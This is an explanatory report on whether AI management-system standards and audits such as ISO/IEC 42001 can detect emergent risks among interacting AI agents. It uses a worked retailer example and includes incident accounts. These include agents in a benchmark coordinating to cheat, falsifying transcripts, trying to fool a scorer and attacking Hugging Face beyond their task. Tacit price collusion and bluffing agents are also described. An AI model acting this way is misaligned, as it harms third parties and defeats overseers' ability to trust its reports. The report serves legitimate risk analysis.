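# Can management-system standards and audits capture emergent risks in multi-agent AI deployments?

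## What are AI management systems, certification audits and multi-agent deployments?

An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation governs its AI. The main international standard for such systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An organisation that follows the standard can pay an outside firm to audit it and, if it passes, receive a certificate to show to customers and regulators. Organisations are also deploying AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and adjust as they go. Some of these agents interact, and some failures appear only when they do. It is not obvious whether a certificate about one organisation is much help in judging the risk of these failures, especially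 when the agents belong to different organisations.

### Standards for organisations

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation governs an activity, not for any particular product. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO 14001 for environmental impact and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as these standards, so a company with a security management system can extend it to AI. The standard's definition of a management system, available in iTeh's *Information technology* (2023), is not specific to software. It covers the connected parts of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and processes to achieve them.

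ISO (2023) describes the working method as a cycle called plan-do-check-act. For example, a bank might have a chatbot that answers questions about fees. In the planning stage, the bank decides which of its AI systems the management system will cover, writes a policy, assesses what could go wrong and chooses controls, such as having staff read every answer about mortgages before it is sent. The bank then runs the chatbot with those controls and keeps records. In the checking stage, it measures the results, conducts internal audits and reports the findings to senior management. If customers still received wrong answers, the bank acts by finding and correcting the cause, then repeats the cycle. The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 roughly follow these stages, although an introductory note says that the work need not follow the order of the clauses.

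The bank decides, in its own risk criteria, how many wrong answers about fees the chatbot can give before there are too many. The cycle contains no pass mark. ISO describes the standard as a practical way of managing AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

Auditors can certify an organisation only against a management-system standard that contains requirements. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* separates these standards (Type A) from those that offer only guidance (Type B). ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A. The distinction matters for new kinds of risk because an auditor has no grounds for faulting an organisation that ignored a risk discussed only in guidance.

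### Certificates, product approvals and tests

In these standards, an audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging how far an organisation meets stated criteria. An organisation can audit itself (a first-party audit) or its suppliers (a second-party audit). A certification audit is a third-party audit, in which an outside certification body examines whether a management system meets its standard.

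People often assume that certification means more than it does. ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) set out the limits of a quality certificate in their joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. ISO 9001 sets requirements for the organisation's management system, "not for its products". A certificate should give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply good products, but it does not certify the products themselves or guarantee that every one will be good. IAF and ISO make the same point about the food safety standard ISO 22000, noting that a certified food company may still have to recall food.

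Product certification is a separate activity in which, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), the certifier verifies that a product, service or process meets requirements in a contract, regulation or specification. Model testing involves running a model on chosen tasks and scoring its output, which provides evidence about that model on those tasks. Tests and product approvals are both component-level assessments, meaning that they judge one agent, model or product by itself. None of these can replace another. A model can do well on every test even if the company that runs it doesn't know who is allowed to change its instructions, and excellent company records don't guarantee a good model.

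Each certificate also has a limited scope, which the organisation sets itself, subject to considerations listed in the standard. A scope statement identifies the parts, products and activities of the organisation that the certificate covers. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services in scope, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A customer that builds on Copilot and wants its own certificate can use Microsoft's in the assessment, but it must still engage an assessor to examine its own controls and implementation.

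### Who issues certificates, and who checks the issuers

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so the term "ISO-certified" is imprecise. Certification bodies independent of ISO audit organisations that use AI and issue the certificates. A certification body can itself seek accreditation, which ISO defines as formal recognition by an independent body that the certifier operates according to international standards.

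The accreditor is usually a national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States. BSI (2026), a certification body, announced in March that it was the first to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by all three of ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) published a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, in July, reasoning that auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge. ANAB now includes it in its accreditation requirements.

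Accreditation bodies check one another by peer evaluation under the standard ISO/IEC 17011. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the arrangement through which countries recognise each other's accredited certificates, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). It replaced the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories.

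All of this is voluntary in most countries. A certifier may work without accreditation, and ISO says this does not necessarily make it disreputable. Two certificates to the same standard can therefore reflect quite different amounts of checking.

### Agents, and what can arise between them

The fullest recent treatment of how organisations can govern interacting agents is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. It defines an agent as a large language model together with software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step towards its goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, observes the result, and repeats. A program without that loop, such as one that sends a single prompt and prints the answer, is not an agent. Words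 like "plan" and "negotiate" are shorthand for patterns in what the software does and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

A multi-agent deployment is two or more agents in use whose actions can affect the others' information or behaviour. They might be linked by direct messages, structured calls between programs, or a folder where they read and write files. Copies of one agent count separately because each works from its own context. A company can therefore have a multi-agent deployment that nobody designed. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and report that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, with coding tools the main exception, but that different employees' agents could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

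Many of the failures in such deployments start as one agent's mistake, which other agents accept and pass on. Emergent risk covers only risks of harm that arise from interaction between agents and that nobody could find by examining each agent alone. An interaction hazard is a specific state of the combined system, produced by interaction, that can lead to harm.

An invented case from Reid and colleagues shows the difference between an emergent risk and an interaction hazard. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary of the request, but the summary lacks the departure airport and cabin class because the contractor never mentioned them. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.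 The emergent risk is the general one that two agents, each doing something reasonable, will together do something wrong. The interaction hazard is the particular state in which the booking agent holds an incomplete request and has filled in the gaps without asking. The hazard is much easier to put on a checklist than the general risk, because someone could describe it in advance, look for it and prevent it, for example with a form that has compulsory fields.

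### Who can reach which agents

An organisation's options for managing these risks depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. It sets their objectives and permissions, controls the medium they communicate through, and can change any of them on its own authority. Renting a model from an AI company does not change this, because the organisation and its vendor then jointly run one agent.

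In federated governance, several organisations run their agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants or an intermediary, such as a marketplace operator, may set these rules, which govern interactions between agents, including message formats, identity checks and liability. Each organisation can control and inspect only its own agents, and it keeps its logs to itself unless the rules require sharing.

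Open environments have no common authority. An organisation controls its own agents but distrusts everyone else's by default, so it has to contain and verify each interaction. Participants may voluntarily adopt shared standards, which set a minimum baseline, but no central body backs them.

Organisations can easily mistake which setting they are in. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may consider the system internal. But if a customer uses an AI browser to talk to it, the system now includes an agent that the firm does not control. The same happens when a supplier uses an agent to negotiate with the firm.

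### A retailer and its supplier

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a retailer runs four AI agents. One of them, the purchasing agent, deals with a fifth agent that belongs to a supplier.

| Agent | What it reads | What it does | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | Sales, refunds and current prices | Writes a nightly forecast of sales for each product | May write forecasts only |
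| Purchasing | The forecast and stock levels | Negotiates and places orders with the supplier | €50,000 per order without human sign-off |
| Pricing | The forecast, stock levels and competitors' prices | Changes prices several times a day | Within 15% of the list price |
| Refunds | Customers' requests and order histories | Grants or refuses refunds | €200 per refund |
| Supplier's sales agent | The supplier's stock and incoming orders | Quotes prices and delivery dates | Set by the supplier |

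The retailer approved its four agents separately. The team responsible for each agent tested it on its own job, proposed the limit in the table and obtained the risk committee's signature. The retailer has not seen the results of any checks the supplier ran on its sales agent. The retailer's four agents are under singular governance. The two companies trade under a standing agreement that covers dealings between their agents, so the purchasing agent and the sales agent interact under federated governance. Without that agreement, they would be in an open environment.

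Most components of multi-agent deployments already exist. Reid and colleagues note that Pactum's AI agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. They also note that major retailers use autonomous systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors.

### Permit, require, verify

Whether a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and its audits can capture interaction hazards may well depend on what "capture" means, and it can mean at least three things.

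The weakest claim is that the standard permits an organization to look for interaction hazards. The retailer's risk team could use its management system to study how its four agents affect one another and to record the results. Establishing this only requires showing that nothing in the standard's text rules it out.

A stronger claim is that the standard requires the search. If so, a retailer that had assessed its four agents only one at a time would fail to conform, however careful each assessment was. Establishing this claim takes a requirement, not just a note or guidance, whose wording covers interactions between the agents.

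The strongest claim is that the audit verifies the retailer's search for emergent risks. This means the auditor asks for the retailer's analysis of how the agents behave together and can tell a serious analysis from boilerplate. Whether auditors can do this cannot be determined from the text of the standard, because it depends on how much time they have, what they know and what they are allowed to see.

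A standard can require something that auditors never properly check. The reverse is less likely, because auditors measure an organisation against stated criteria and have no basis for faulting a missing search if the criteria don't mention it. All three claims are about searching, and even a conscientious search that an auditor has verified can miss the hazard. The claims are also easy to confuse because they sound alike. A vendor who says that its certificate "covers" multi-agent risk may be telling the truth in the first sense, while the customer understands the
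 claim in the third.

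## Why can agents that are each acceptable be unsafe together?

The retailer's risk committee approved the purchasing agent based on how it behaved in a test, with a forecast of a certain quality and a certain kind of supplier. In real use, the other agents determine those conditions, and they can change them without breaking any of their own rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single AI system may work as intended locally and still contribute to significant harm globally.

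Five mechanisms account for most of the ways this can happen. The retailer's figures illustrate how quickly small numbers combine and are not estimates of how often real agents fail.

### Errors passed along

The agents make four handoffs per product each night. The forecast goes to the purchasing agent and the pricing agent, the purchasing agent sends an order to the supplier's sales agent, and the sales agent sends back a quote. Over five nights that makes 20 handoffs. If each is correct 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At least one error is therefore passed on in nearly one week out of five, even though most people would approve a handoff that works 99% of the time. For 99% of weeks to be free of errors, each handoff would have to be about 99.95% reliable, or wrong once in 2,000 times.

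This assumes that no agent notices a bad input. If the receiving agents caught half of the errors, the weekly figure would rise to about 90%. They may well catch fewer, as Reid and colleagues cite a study in which later agents in a chain corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. A forecast of 4,000 units instead of 400 is still a valid number, so the purchasing agent will accept it unless someone has given it a range to check against. An error can also have greater consequences as it passes between agents, since the purchasing agent turns a wrong number into a binding order.

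Strictly speaking, this mechanism is barely emergent, because the errors begin inside single agents and testing each agent would reveal the 1% error rate. But those tests would not show how many handoffs there are, or whether anyone compares the final order with what the shop needed.

### Limits that add up

For example, a retailer might buy a product for €180 and list it at €400. The pricing agent is allowed to take 15% off, which lowers the price to €340 and the profit to €160. The refunds agent is allowed to give back up to €200, which leaves a profit of €20 on a full-price sale. A committee that checked each limit separately against the margin would have found a profit both times. But a customer who buys at the reduced price and then receives the maximum refund has paid only €140, a 65% discount that nobody decided to offer, and the retailer has lost €40.

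Repetition has a similar effect. The purchasing agent may spend up to €50,000 per order without human sign-off. If the sales agent offers faster delivery for small consignments, the purchasing agent might reasonably split one large purchase into six orders of €45,000. It would then commit €270,000 without human review, even though neither agent had evaded the limit. The committee set the limit per order, presumably because it expected orders to arrive one at a time.

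Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern with a shared budget. Several agents draw on a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid software service. Each uses credits whenever that helps its own task, and together they exhaust the pool before it resets. All the agents then stall, even those that used little. The usual remedy is a cap on total use, enforced at a point that all the agents' actions pass through.

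### Shared causes

A natural response to both problems is to add checkers. Suppose the retailer places three AI reviewers between the purchasing agent and the supplier, and each misses 5% of faulty orders. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same faulty order 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or once in 8,000 faulty orders.

Now suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that all three share. Perhaps they run on the same model, and that model misreads a certain date format. The shared cause makes all three fail together on 0.2 × 5%, or 1%, of faulty orders. The independent misses add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. So the panel lets through about one faulty order in 100, roughly 80 times as many as in the first calculation. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness would hardly help, because they would miss the same 1%.

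Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that are shared. The retailer can measure one reviewer's miss rate by testing that reviewer alone, but to measure beta it has to run all the reviewers on the same cases and compare their mistakes. Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, treat these shared failures, known as common-cause failures, as one of the problems safety engineers face when vouching for systems of software agents.

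Hammond and colleagues expect shared causes to be common, because a few expensive models are likely to power many agents. Using different models only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of beta, because it covers only cases where both models failed, but it counts against any scheme that treats agreement as a sign of truth. Agents that can see one another's answers also tend to move towards the majority view, so reviewers that vote independently are more useful than reviewers that confer. The retailer can list the models behind its own agents, but it cannot find out which model runs the supplier's agent unless the trading agreement requires disclosure.

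### Feedback

In a feedback loop, an agent's output passes through other agents and returns to it as input. The loop's gain is the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies a deviation. Deviations die away if the gain is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

The purchasing agent and the sales agent can form such a loop. When orders rise, the sales agent quotes longer delivery times, and when delivery times lengthen, the purchasing agent orders more so as not to run out while it waits. Say that the ideal response passes a deviation on at its original size, and that each company accepts any response within 10% of the ideal. The sales agent overreacts by 5% and the purchasing agent by 10%, so both pass. The gain is 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155, and over ten rounds 1.155¹⁰ comes to about 4.2. An order that began 100 units too large has led to one about 420 units too large, and customers' demand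 has not changed at all. (The spending limit or a full warehouse would stop this eventually.)

If each agent had underreacted by 5% instead, the gain would have been about 0.90, and the excess would have shrunk to 36 units. This stable pair would have passed the same tests as the unstable one, because the tolerance runs from 10% below the critical value to 10% above it. Narrowing the tolerance around the same value would only slow the growth. The companies need to lower the whole range so that every acceptable response is smaller than the deviation that prompted it.

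Reid and colleagues describe a version with many more participants. A seller cuts its price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and they all move to the next seller. Hammond and colleagues add that fast-moving agents leave humans little time to react, as in the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

They also give a theoretical example involving Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learning agent is mathematically proven to settle on the best course of action. Several of them learning side by side, with partly conflicting goals, can cycle without ever settling. This ought to worry anyone who relies on approving components, because even a mathematical guarantee for one agent doesn't carry over to the group.

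### Strategic behaviour

Agents can also do harm by pursuing their goals well. Suppose the retailer and a competitor sell the same product, which has a list price of €100 and costs each of them €80. Every week 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Both pricing agents currently charge €110, so each company earns 500 × €30 = €15,000 a week.

If the retailer's agent drops its price to €109, it wins every customer for a week and earns €29,000. The competitor's agent then retaliates, and both end up at €90, earning €5,000 a week each. Over ten weeks, undercutting earns the retailer €74,000, compared with €150,000 for staying at €110. An agent that adjusts prices to maximise profit over three weeks or more can therefore learn to keep its price there. The two agents have exchanged no messages, and €110 is within the retailer's 15% limit, but customers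 pay €20 more than they would under competition.

Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues stress that it can arise without any developer intending it. Reid and colleagues add a covert form, in which agents hide signals in ordinary text or in the timing and size of bids. They note that the company running the agent typically gains from collusion while consumers bear the cost. The retailer's sales would look good, so its staff would have less reason to look for this hazard than for the others.

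Bargaining can also lead to deception. If the supplier tells its sales agent to secure good terms, the agent might falsely claim that stock is scarce to get a better price. It would have worked out this tactic while running, without anyone at the supplier telling it to bluff.

### Two taxonomies

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it, as when one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would make someone better off and no one worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

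*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, focuses on harm to large parts of society and lists 17 risks in seven categories. The risks come from earlier literature and imagined scenarios, mainly a smart electricity grid and a welfare administration, not from measurements. The five mechanisms correspond roughly to the two lists as follows.

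| Mechanism | Closest entries in Hammond and colleagues | Closest entries in Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed along | Network effects: error propagation | Initial signal propagation; collective quality deterioration |
| Limits that add up | No exact counterpart | Mismanagement of shared resources |
| Shared causes | Network effects: correlated failures | Herding behaviour |
| Feedback | Destabilising dynamics | Strategic misalignment; chaotic negative behaviour |
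| Strategic behaviour | Collusion; conflict | Tacit collusion |

Darius and colleagues also list "lack of system-level safety", meaning unsafe combinations of safe components, which is broad enough to cover the whole table. Both lists include risks that the five mechanisms leave out. Hammond and colleagues include selection pressure, in which aggressive or deceptive agents may spread if users and developers keep the agents that win. Darius and colleagues consider agents that bring a system down by leaving it when they no longer trust it. Either list would provide decent prompts for a risk workshop, but a team could not use them to decide which risks to worry about first, because neither indicates how likely its entries are.

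### When separate approval is enough

Checking every combination of agents soon becomes impractical as agents are added. With n agents, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. The five agents in the retailer's case form 10 pairs and 26 groups. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, and twenty form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Reid and colleagues note that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so one trial of each group would not be enough.

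Many of these groups will not matter, because not all agents interact directly. The supplier's agent, for instance, deals only with the purchasing agent. But agents can still affect each other indirectly. A wave of refunds changes the forecast, which changes the orders, which change the supplier's delivery dates.

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers establish a property of a whole system without testing every combination of components, and it shows when approving components separately is enough. Each component's approval is conditional: if its surroundings satisfy assumption A, the component delivers guarantee G. To approve the whole, the engineer checks that each component's assumptions follow from the others' guarantees and known facts about the outside world, and that the guarantees together imply the desired property. When two components rely on each other, the argument can become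 circular. Engineers usually avoid this by reasoning forward in time, showing that both components start in a good state and that each keeps its guarantee at the next step provided the other has kept its own so far.

Here is how that would go for three of the retailer's agents:

- The purchasing agent guarantees that stock will not exceed four weeks' sales. It assumes that the forecast is within 10% of actual sales.
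- The forecasting agent guarantees a forecast within 10% of actual sales. It assumes that prices stay as they were when it made the forecast.
- The pricing agent guarantees that prices stay within 15% of the list price.

The purchasing agent's assumption matches the forecasting agent's guarantee, but no agent guarantees what the forecasting agent assumes, because a price can stay within 15% of the list price and still move several times a day. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by 2%, a 15% rise cuts them by about a quarter. The forecast is then badly wrong, and the purchasing agent's guarantee about stock no longer holds, even though all three agents would pass their own tests.

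The retailer could fix this by limiting price changes to 3% between forecasts. Sales would then move by about 6% at most, leaving almost four percentage points for forecast errors. Writing the three statements side by side is enough to find the flaw without a joint test.

The method extends to other mechanisms if someone can state the right guarantee, such as a cap on total spending or a rule that each response must be smaller than the deviation that caused it. It fails when nobody will give that guarantee. The supplier might put one in the trading agreement, but the competitor whose prices the pricing agent follows has made no commitment to the retailer.

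### How language models break the assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning works best for components that keep behaving as they did in testing. Agents built on language models often do not, and Reid and colleagues list several reasons why.

These agents often communicate in free text, and a program can't easily check whether a paragraph satisfies an assumption. Fixed fields help, but two companies can read the same field differently. A supplier might use "deadline" to mean the day goods are dispatched, while a retailer uses it to mean the day they arrive, and both agents would then report no problem.

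An agent may also not do what its instructions intend. It interprets them as it runs, so any "guarantee" about its behaviour is only a tendency observed in past runs. That tendency can weaken during a long task as the agent loses track of earlier material, so good behaviour over ten messages is poor evidence about the two-hundredth. The tendency can also depend on which other agents it works with. Agents adapt to one another and sometimes jointly shift the meaning of a term away from what their owners intended, so a result obtained with one partner may not hold with another.

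An agent that can follow a link or accept a new communication channel from a counterparty can acquire partners that nobody considered when writing down the assumptions. Language-model agents also tend to treat a request from another agent as properly authorised, so each agent in a chain may assume that an earlier one checked the authority for a purchase when none of them did.

How much this matters depends on the design. In some of the tightly limited customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues learned about from industry, only one agent is active at a time, and it hands the full context to the next, sometimes in a fixed format. This leaves little room for misunderstanding but gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

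### Does "emergent" only mean "not yet analysed"?

A sceptic might object that anyone with the agents' specifications and a diagram of their connections could have found each of the retailer's problems in advance with a few lines of arithmetic. On this view, calling a risk emergent describes the analyst's failure to do that work rather than a property of the system.

Whether the ordering loop counts as emergent may depend on the definition. Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of the whole that "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components". The loop arguably doesn't meet this definition, because the fourfold growth follows from the two agents' responses once one knows how they are connected. Hammond and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires the whole to do something that none of its parts does when viewed individually, and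 this must be more than accumulation. By that definition the loop is emergent even though its growth can be calculated, while the errors in 20 handoffs probably are not.

Researchers who write about emergence also give the sceptic some support. Darius and colleagues leave out "strong emergence", in which entirely new systems arise on several levels, because they see no example of agents producing it. Hammond and colleagues call discussion of emergent goals and capabilities in groups of advanced agents quite speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case that posed an obvious risk.

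Still, even a complete analysis does not always yield a prediction. In a chaotic system, a difference too small to measure at the start grows until it dominates the outcome, so someone could prove that a system is chaotic and still not know what it will do next month. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical work that finds chaos in many arrangements of learning agents, and more often as the number of agents rises, although they knew of no instance in frontier AI systems. A more ordinary obstacle is that the analysis may need a number that nobody has. The invented purchasing agent overreacts by exactly 10%, but a real agent's response might vary with the wording of the quote.

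It would be good news for auditing if the sceptic were mostly right. Another method might still find a risk that examining each agent alone would miss. If a hazard follows from the documented behaviour of the agents and their connections, an organisation that missed it did not finish its analysis and cannot claim that the failure was unforeseeable. An auditor could then ask to see that analysis: which agents share a model, what the separate limits add up to, which loops exist, and which assumptions have no matching guarantee. Where calculation cannot settle the question, the auditor could ask whether the organisation knows this and how it would notice trouble and stop it. The retailer's committee could have calculated the combined discount before it signed, but it could not have calculated the gain of the ordering loop by itself, because the supplier holds one of the two numbers.

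## What has gone wrong when AI agents interact?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all the agents, but together they formed a multi-agent deployment that nobody had designed.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

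### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers accidentally made roughly 30–40% of the tasks impossible to solve by the intended route. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

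While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks came across one another. One posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July the total had exceeded 70,000 messages and files. The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that took these on often passed parts to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest.

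Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. That effort led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material showing how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

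METR also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The falsifications it found were small tests, and the agents always reasoned about tricking the automated scorer, not people. That is little reassurance for auditors, who rely on the same kind of record.

Assessing each agent alone would probably have revealed part of the problem. The agents were looking for ways to cheat before they met any others, so an evaluator who gave a single agent an impossible task could have seen that tendency. But the evaluator would not have seen hundreds of agents organise themselves around cheating. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability likely could not have reached by itself. Some of the experiments made no sense for a lone agent, because it would have wrecked its own run and had nobody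 to pass the result to. METR cautions that the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

There were also signs before the attack. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system, and its transcript already mentions messages left by other agents. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused several evaluations while it dealt with the weakness, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Someone looking for this hazard in early July would have learned more from the records of the agents' shared system than from another test of a single agent.

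The investigation has serious limits, most of which METR acknowledges. It covers only 26 June to 13 July, and leaves out earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact the published text, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that the investigators could not query. The investigators had access to a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Most transcripts were too long to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

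For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyber misuse. METR thinks such filters would likely have blocked many of the actions. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a large group of capable agents can do together, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a commercial product with its safeguards on.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, passed on an early report that, in a similar case, OpenAI agents working on a web research benchmark had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

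### Four days spent on a list that never existed

The AI Village is a public demonstration in which the website AI Digest gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and a long-term goal. In May and June 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with a matching name, and created an empty one. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list.

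People watching repeatedly told the agents that the mailing list had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it. The agents formed a similar belief that responses to their sign-up form had been lost. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which the operator told them that one agent had probably made this up and that all of them had then saved it to memory. Near the end, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the mailing list from its own mailbox, but the result contained only the agents themselves and the help desk.

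A test of o3 alone would have found that it made things up. AI Digest thought o3 did this far more than the other agents, and during the same project o3 also invented a budget and a phone. A tester could also have fed false statements to the other agents to see whether they accepted them. Testers would have been less likely to predict how long the error would last. Once all four agents had the list in their notes, any agent that checked with the other three would have found that they agreed with it.

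This is an operator's own account of one episode. The models are now old, and the damage was slight. The agents ran for only two hours a day, and 23 people still came to the event. The case is useful mainly because it is easy to follow. As in the retailer's 20 handoffs, an error passed from one agent to the rest, but here the agents' memories then made it harder to correct.

### How ordinary tasks fail

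Single incidents cannot show which kinds of failure are common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of agents at work in seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 modes with the help of expert annotators, and call this classification MAST.

About 44% of the failures came from what MAST calls system design, which includes agents that ignored the task instructions or repeated steps they had already finished. Another 32.3% came under "inter-agent misalignment", and most of the rest were failures to check the work properly. (*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) prints matching percentages as results for its own agents. The match is so close that they probably come from the original study, so they should not count as a replication.)

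The 32.3% probably overstates the share of failures that are emergent. The category includes going ahead with an unclear request instead of asking (6.8%) and drifting off the task (7.4%), both of which an agent working alone for a human can do. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring what another agent said plainly require a second agent, but together they make up under 3% of failures. A tester could therefore have found most of the failure types in MAST by examining agents one at a time, but could not have learned how often each would occur once the agents were connected.

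MAST also misses some failures that matter for the retailer and its supplier, because its records come from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, published in October 2026, classifies failures between agents that work for different people or organisations and keep private information. It finds that some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST because they can arise only with separate owners or private information. Of its five modes concerning discovery and delegation, two have no counterpart in MAST, two are sharper versions of MAST modes, and one is the same in both. One of the two new modes is a capability that the other agents never discover.

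### Does adding agents multiply errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison of a single agent and four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every configuration had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so that differences in results would come from how the agents were organised.

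The study's most striking result is that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator. It would be natural to read this as meaning that the first kind of team made 17 times as many mistakes, but it doesn't. The figures estimate how much extra computing work came from failures of coordination. For finished tasks, Kim and colleagues use a different ratio:

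error amplification = (1 − team's success rate) ÷ (1 − single agent's success rate)

This came to only about 1.1 to 1.3. The agents in the independent teams also never exchanged messages, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The 17.2 figure is therefore mostly evidence of what happens when nobody checks the work, and little evidence of how agents influence one another.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On a financial analysis benchmark, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centrally coordinated team 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. By the formula above, the team's error rate was about 0.57 times the single agent's. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 17.0% for an independent team, a relative fall of 70%. The team's error rate was about 1.9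 times the single agent's.

Single-agent tests did help predict some of this. When one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse. A statistical model built from such measurements picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations Kim and colleagues had held back from it. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it was much better at ranking designs than at predicting how well a given design would work. These results also measure task completion rather than harm, and a team of agents that completes more financial analyses may still do something its owner would never have approved.

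### Worse conduct from the same model

Several newer experiments study agents' behavior directly by giving the same task to one agent and to a group of agents running on the same model, then comparing the results. If the group does worse, an assessment of the single agent cannot reveal the difference.

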